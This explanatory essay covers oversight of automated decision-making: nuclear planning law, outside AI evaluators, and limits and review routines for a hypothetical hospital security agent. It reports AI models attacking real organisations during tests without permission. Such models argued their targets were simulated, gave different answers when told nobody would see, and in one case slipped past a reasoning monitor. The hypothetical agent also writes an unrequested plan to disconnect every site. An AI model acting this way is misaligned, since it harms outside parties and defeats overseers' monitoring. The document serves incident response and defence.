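Most rules on automated force require human involvement, but few specify when the human must decide. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining them. A commander could argue that writing a rule in January counts as exercising judgment over a missile the system fires in June.

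A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June 2026 would be more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require autonomous weapons to have a way for people to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The military would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

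Letting a person intervene is a weaker limit than requiring their approval, because the system can act first. It is useful only if the person has time to notice the action and stop it, and the operator in the Tornado case barely had time. The records would help investigators afterwards.

The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed also banning AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the bill would not do so. That omission matters because the target staff in Omaha had so much influence on the SIOP without any authority to launch it. By mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were comparing the committee's text with a version the full House had passed, so the final wording was still open. A defence act from December 2024 already makes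 it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though Shanahan notes that the agreement was not binding. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

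According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that both sides agreed no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

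A ship's automatic defences would need a person involved in every shot under the first description, but might need nobody under the second, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a week later that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Even the stricter description leaves room for authority given in advance. A president was "involved" in the Furtherance instructions because he approved them, but he would have been dead or missing when a commander carried them out.

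The law is clearer for the hospital. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into or damage someone else's computer without permission, with no exception for victims who strike back. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2017 and again in 2019 to create a limited exception, but it didn't pass. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no such exception either.

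The managers therefore couldn't authorise the agent to disable the outside server. They could ask the company that hosts the server to take it down, or report it to the police. Microsoft has obtained court orders to take over servers that criminals used to control hijacked computers. These routes take hours or days, but the hospital can block its own connections to the server at once, which gives it most of the protection that disabling the server would.

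### Limits for the hospital agent

The managers could set these limits on the plans they have approved:

| Action | Who decides | Cap | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate ordinary office computers | The agent | 20 at once, for four hours each | The agent releases them after four hours |
| Disconnect one or two sites, leaving emergency departments online | The agent for the first 15 minutes, then the duty manager | Two sites, for eight hours in total | The sites stay offline, up to the cap, while the agent keeps calling |
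| Lock clinical staff out of their accounts | The duty manager and a senior doctor together | One site, for one hour | The agent does not act |
| Delete accounts or wipe machines | The head of security | Only after someone has checked the backup | The agent does not act |
| Act against anyone else's computer | Nobody | None allowed | The agent reports the address to the duty manager |

The second row contains the hardest choice. If the sites reconnect automatically after 15 minutes, an attacker only has to stop the duty manager from answering the phone. If they stay offline, the agent gains eight hours of authority whenever nobody answers. Staying offline is better on the figures above, but only if missed calls are rare.

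The hospital should therefore list three people for the agent to call, on telephones that don't use its network. If each misses one call in ten, independently of the others, all three will miss their calls in only one alarm in 1,000. The risk is higher if all three are at the same event, so the hospital should also plan their rota to avoid this.

A gate should enforce the caps, and the agent should have no way to change the gate's settings. The gate should count the total time offline across all the agent's requests, including requests from any helper programs it has created. The agent must not pass its authority on to those helpers. When Astra gave its helper every available permission, it passed on its authority roughly as Felt had passed on his, but on a smaller scale and without officers who could use their judgment.

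The gate could break down, or an attacker could take control of it. If it stops working, it should refuse new requests, and engineers at each site should know which cable to unplug by hand. They should also practise reconnecting the cable, since an attacker who controlled the gate could cut off the hospital.

The agent's authority to disconnect sites should expire after 90 days. The managers should renew it well before then, but only after checking how many alarms were genuine and how often nobody answered. If it lapses, the agent should still be able to isolate single computers, so that a missed renewal doesn't leave the network undefended.

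## Keeping plans under review and handling one that was not reported

The managers of the hospital group have cut the agent's ransomware plan to two sites and put a gate between the agent and the network. The plan will still go out of date. The group may open a seventh site, the developer may replace the model with a newer version, or attackers may change their methods. The managers need a routine for reviewing approved plans and a procedure for when someone finds a plan that is missing from the register.

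### A routine for review

The plan register already lists each plan's trigger, actions, owner and date of last review. The managers should add the permissions each plan needs and the model version on which they last tested it. Then, when the model or its permissions change, someone can search the register for the affected plans.

Reviews on fixed dates catch changes that nobody noticed. If the managers review a plan every *T* days and changes happen at random, a change waits *T*/2 days on average before anyone considers its effect on the plan. That is six months for a yearly review and 45 days for one every 90 days. Both delays are too long for a change the managers know about, so some events should prompt a review at once.

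| Event | What could go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Tacit plans change while every written plan stays the same | The same simulated emergencies on the old and new versions |
| The agent gains a permission or a connection | A harmless plan acquires a way to do damage | Every plan that could use it |
| Attackers change their methods | The trigger responds to the wrong events | Recent alarms, and how many were genuine |
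| The hospital changes | Old limits no longer protect patients | The doctors' estimates of harm |

A model update can change behaviour a great deal. Anthropic built a simulated security exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30%. A customer who tested only one version and assumed the other behaved the same way would have been badly wrong.

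The managers must also allow for chance when they compare versions. Suppose they run each version through 200 simulations and the old one breaks the two-site limit once. If the new one breaks it four times, the difference may be due to chance, because if the versions were equally careful, the new one would still account for at least four of the five breaches about 19% of the time. If the new one breaks the limit eight times, the chance of a split at least that unfavourable to it falls to about 2%, and the managers should hold back the update until they know why.

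All this takes staff time. Suppose the register holds 12 serious plans that take three hours each to test and 108 small ones that take 15 minutes each to reread. Testing the serious plans four times a year and rereading the small ones once takes 171 hours. Retesting the serious plans after each of four model updates a year adds 144 hours, for a total of 315, or about six hours a week. Testing all 120 plans every quarter, at three hours each, would take 1,440 hours a year, and the reviewers would probably start to skim.

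The nuclear planners also had a routine, but it was slow. According to GAO, the target staff made minor changes to the SIOP during the year and held significant ones for the next annual plan. Officials said adding them to the current plan would be too disruptive and could make it "unworkable". The hospital managers can suspend any plan they can't correct quickly, so that it doesn't stay in force while it waits for changes.

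### Civilian review of American war plans

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the Defense Department, made the review of military contingency plans a legal duty. It required the secretary of defense to give the chairman of the Joint Chiefs written guidance every year on preparing and reviewing the plans. The guidance needed the president's approval and had to specify what forces planners could count on. The act also required the under secretary of defense for policy, a civilian, to help the secretary write the guidance and review the plans.

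Reviewers need written guidance to judge a plan by more than whether it seems sensible, and the secretary needs their reviews to know whether anyone followed the guidance.

In the process that grew out of the act, the secretary's office issues Contingency Planning Guidance. The Joint Staff then writes the JSCP, which assigns plans to the regional commanders and divides the main combat forces among them, as Nuclear Brief's *The Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP) Nuclear Supplement* (2005) explains. While commanders are still writing their most important plans, they take them to senior civilians in meetings called in-progress reviews. A civilian can then question an assumption before the commander's staff has done months of detailed work that depends on it.

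In 1991, GAO described similar contacts over the nuclear plan. Before civilian officials changed their guidance, they asked the target staff how it would interpret the new wording and what effect the change would have on the SIOP. The hospital managers could easily do the same by giving a draft mandate to a copy of the agent, asking what plans it would prepare, and rewriting any sentence that produced a bad one.

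Reviews can also catch ambiguous language before a plan has to be used. The 1996 nuclear supplement to the JSCP described situations in which a commander might ask for the "selective release" of nuclear weapons. A later version apparently dropped the term because officials had decided it had several definitions and might confuse planners.

The act alone did not make the nuclear plan visible. According to GAO, "select individuals" in one Pentagon office were responsible for overseeing the plan, and civilians did not see clearly how far it departed from its guidance until the 1989–1991 review.

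### What Congress and the public could see

People outside the Pentagon saw much less. GAO wrote its 1991 account for two members of Congress, John McCain and John Kasich. Its auditors could not see the policy documents or the plan, so they worked from manuals, directives, an overview briefing and interviews. Officials told them that the review just completed had significantly changed the guidance, but did not say how. Only the Pentagon, which had described the process to the auditors, could check their account. It read a draft and said it was factually accurate.

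GAO accurately reported that civilians regularly oversaw the targeting process. But its auditors could not read the plan, so they had no way to learn that its smallest "limited" option involved nearly 1,000 missiles.

Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas complained that Congress could not judge which nuclear weapons to buy without knowing the plan for using them. GAO's findings support him. Strategic Air Command started from the SIOP's current targets when it projected how many weapons it would need, so Congress was paying for weapons partly on the basis of a target list it couldn't read. Current law requires only limited reports, such as notice of changes in the strategy for using nuclear weapons, and does not require the Pentagon to hand over the plan itself.

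Members of the public who asked for documents had even less success. When the Pentagon released the 1996 nuclear supplement, the officer responsible deleted every section marked secret or top secret. The law requires a fresh judgment on each passage, according to Nuclear Brief, which appealed and lost. In 2002 the Pentagon refused to release any of a later version, including the kinds of section it had released three years before.

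The fragments were still informative. One passage lists 18 things that planners had to consider when preparing a nuclear attack in a regional war. Six are blacked out, but the rest include the estimated deaths from the explosions and fallout, and other ways to achieve the same objective. So outsiders learned that planners had to estimate deaths, but not whether their estimates were good.

### Weighing leaks against review

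Keeping defensive plans secret is useful because an attacker who reads the hospital's register learns what triggers each plan and what the agent will leave undefended. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely but might also notice a mistake.

Suppose each reader independently has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the plan and a 30% chance of spotting a particular serious flaw.

| Readers | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance that someone spots the flaw |
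|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 83% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 92% | Almost 100% |

With these invented numbers, the first five readers provide most of the benefit and add little risk. In practice, they would provide less benefit if they all overlooked the same things, so the hospital should choose readers with different jobs, such as a ward nurse as well as security engineers.

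A common compromise is the cleared reviewer, an outsider who reads the secret material, promises to protect it and publishes only conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked this way with Anthropic. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR used a version of Anthropic's risk report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of the company's internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

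The public has to take a cleared reviewer's conclusions partly on trust, but the reviewer can at least say how much. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

The situation was very different by November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR also published a table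 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers of that assessment know roughly how much was withheld but cannot check the reasoning that depends on it. This is still an improvement on 1991, because METR's staff had seen the evidence and GAO's auditors had not. The hospital could agree the same terms with an outside reviewer, who might tell patients' representatives that "two of nine findings rest on details we can't publish".

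### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and brought in outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors, and that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish.

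OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Outsiders | What they can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's auditors, 1991 | Manuals, directives, a briefing and interviews, but no plan | The Pentagon decided what they could see in the first place |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
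| Four organisations at OpenAI | What falls within an agreed scope | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Critics doubt that this amounts to oversight. A month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed connections that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

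Funding raises a similar problem, since Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. There were also no agreed standards for the evaluators to apply.

Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Evaluators without legal power can still have an effect. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic's staff found a serious incident that the company's own search had missed. They seem to have looked harder because METR might notice omissions.

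SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) to undergo an independent audit every year starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law of its kind.

These arrangements concern the developers' models and safety practices, so they wouldn't reveal that one hospital's agent had prepared a plan from its own notes and local instructions. But an evaluator might find a general tendency in the model that the hospital's copy shares. The managers should therefore read the published reviews of their model and ask the developer about any redactions that affect security work.

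### Too few reviewers

A right to review plans is of little use if nobody has time to exercise it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon oversees its AI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sets policy for what it calls Responsible AI, and the armed services and agencies carry it out. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026.

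According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's detailed account of the same report, a 2023 memo authorised ten positions for Responsible AI in the central office. Three were filled in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 implementation plan were still incomplete.

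The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities. Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter fixing how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

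The services and agencies do most of the checking, so the ratio of 378 uses to three people, or 126 each, overstates the problem. GAO asked ten of them about one use of AI each, and nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or taken steps towards one. But four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms. GAO cautions that ten cases can't represent the whole department.

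The Pentagon office that oversees the testing of new weapons is also short of people. GAO found that after large cuts in 2025, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Meanwhile, the department's leaders want to adopt AI faster.

The hospital's six hours a week could disappear in the same way. The managers should write them into a named person's job, name a deputy, and tell the board whenever a review is overdue. If a serious plan goes unreviewed for too long, the agent's authority to carry it out should lapse.

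### When an unreported plan turns up

Suppose an engineer preparing for a quarterly review finds a script that the agent wrote four months ago. If the hospitals' central login server doesn't respond for ten minutes, the script will try to disconnect all six sites. The script isn't in the register, and the managers have never heard of it.

They should take these steps, roughly in this order:

1. Disable the trigger. An engineer stops the scheduled script and sets the gate to refuse any request to disconnect more than one site without approval. The agent can keep doing its other work, so the network still has a defender.
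2. Preserve the records. Before anyone deletes or edits anything, the engineer copies the script, the agent's notes and logs, its instructions, its permissions and the exact version of the model.
3. Check other copies of the agent, including helpers it has created, backups and any agents at other organisations that run from the same setup.
4. Establish whether someone requested the plan, the agent inferred it from an instruction, or the agent made it without either.
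5. Correct the cause and test the correction.
6. Report what happened to everyone who needs to know.

Stopping the plan comes first because the login server could fail at any moment. If the engineer can copy the records within a minute or two, it makes sense to do that at the same time. Nobody should question the agent until the copies are safe, since it may tidy up its notes after the conversation. A tacit plan has no scheduled script to stop, so only the gate can block it.

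People find it hard to decide when a strange discovery counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds in the AI industry for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation procedures in advance and practise them. The hospital could require staff who find an unreported plan that could affect a ward to tell the head of security immediately, at any hour.

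The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a good example of a fast response in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack an open-source software project during a test with internet access. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, staff declared an incident and contained it within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs. The other models apparently accounted for only one, in 79 runs.

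The security team spotted the incident from network traffic, without first having to interpret the agents' reasoning. A hospital can also watch for unexpected connections, but this would detect a plan only once the agent had begun to act on it.

Checking other copies for the same behaviour can take more than one search. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own security tests for similar behaviour and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, which it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. One of those contained the fourth incident, from January, which was discovered during the preparations for METR.

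Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The first scan took little compute, which made the larger search possible, but Claude did not review transcripts that the scan failed to flag. The hospital could similarly search every machine for scripts that mention the network switches, then have someone read the results.

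In all these cases, models acted recklessly while trying to complete a task during tests, and were not carrying out standing contingency plans. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. The cases are useful here because investigators had to explain behaviour that nobody had asked for, and their first explanation was wrong.

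### Testing the explanation

Anthropic said in July that its incidents were closer to operational failures. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models kept describing the internet as simulated in their written reasoning, so they seem to have attacked real systems believing that these were part of the exercise.

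By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It had rerun the models from chosen points in the saved transcripts, editing the evidence to see whether their actions changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought nothing was real, stronger signs that the situation was real should have stopped it. Those signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

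In another experiment, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. It also concluded that it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

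The same method produced a different result for Claude Opus 4.7. That model had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented that incident, but would probably have been less effective with Mythos 5.

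In a third incident, an internal research model correctly identified its surroundings as real and stopped its attack, but when investigators reran it, it usually carried on attacking. The hospital managers therefore can't rely on their agent's judgment just because it once declined to carry out a dangerous plan.

AISI's replays of its own incident had shown that Mythos 5 would attack even when it said that doing so was harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Models from other providers behaved similarly, though less prominently. The paper recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

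The two inquiries agree that the model's account of itself was a poor guide to why it acted. Such an account can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Replays have their own weakness, since a model in a replay really is in a simulation and may detect this.

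The hospital can use replays to find out where its unreported script came from. The engineer makes several copies of the agent, removes the script from all of them, and simulates a failure of the login server. Each copy lacks something different, and the engineer counts how often it prepares or orders the disconnection of all six sites. The results might look like this:

| Copy | Runs with all six sites |
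|---|---|
| Agent with its notes | 18 of 20 |
| Agent without its notes | 17 of 20 |
| Agent without its notes or an old instruction to "take all necessary steps" | 2 of 20 |
| A different model with the old instruction and no notes | 15 of 20 |

Here the old instruction makes a large difference, while the notes make almost none. A different model responds to the instruction in much the same way, so the agent most likely inferred the plan from this careless sentence, which the managers forgot to delete. If the third copy had still disconnected everything in 17 runs, the tendency would probably come from the model itself. If the count had fallen once the notes were removed, the engineer would look for who or what put the idea in them. For example, a member of staff may have asked for the plan in a message months ago and then left.

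The engineer should also question a copy of the agent and compare its answer with the replays. In Anthropic's interviews, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Since an agent's answer may depend on who it expects to see it, the engineer should trust the replays more.

### Correcting the cause and reporting it

The correction depends on what the replays show. If someone requested the plan, the managers need to find out why the request bypassed the register. If the agent inferred the plan from an instruction, they rewrite the instruction and repeat the simulation. If the plan comes from the model, it is harder to correct, because a hospital that rents its model can't retrain it. The managers can tighten the gate, tell the developer and consider a different model.

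Investigators don't always find a complete cause. Anthropic searched its training data and could not identify a single reason for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found that more training on good conduct reduced the problem in a separate test. It also strengthened its monitoring and added tests modelled on the incidents, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the wider security measures, including conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. The company believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented the incidents whatever the models were inclined to do.

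The temporary restrictions should stay until the agent passes the new tests. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes this point about far larger emergencies, in which an AI system might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines. If people lift the containment before removing the threat, they face the same emergency again. The equivalent in the hospital would be to restore the agent's permissions after deleting the script but not the old instruction, which could produce another one.

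The managers can report the facts before they know the cause. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents in July with a note that it would update the account, then corrected its explanation six weeks later. AISI published its incident report after a week and its findings on the model's behaviour after about twelve weeks. An early report lets other people check their own systems, but the managers should label its explanation as provisional. The hospital should tell its board, the doctors whose wards the plan would have affected, and the developer. If the agent itself reported the plan, the managers should say so in the report and keep their promise not to treat the plan as a breach.

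Developers also have legal deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

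Neither law puts a duty on the hospital, which only uses a model. A plan that never ran would probably not count as a critical safety incident either, since California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The managers should therefore set their own deadlines, such as an hour to block the plan, a day to inform the doctors and three days to send the developer the preserved records. They could also ask for a contract term that requires the developer to warn them within three days if another customer finds a similar plan.
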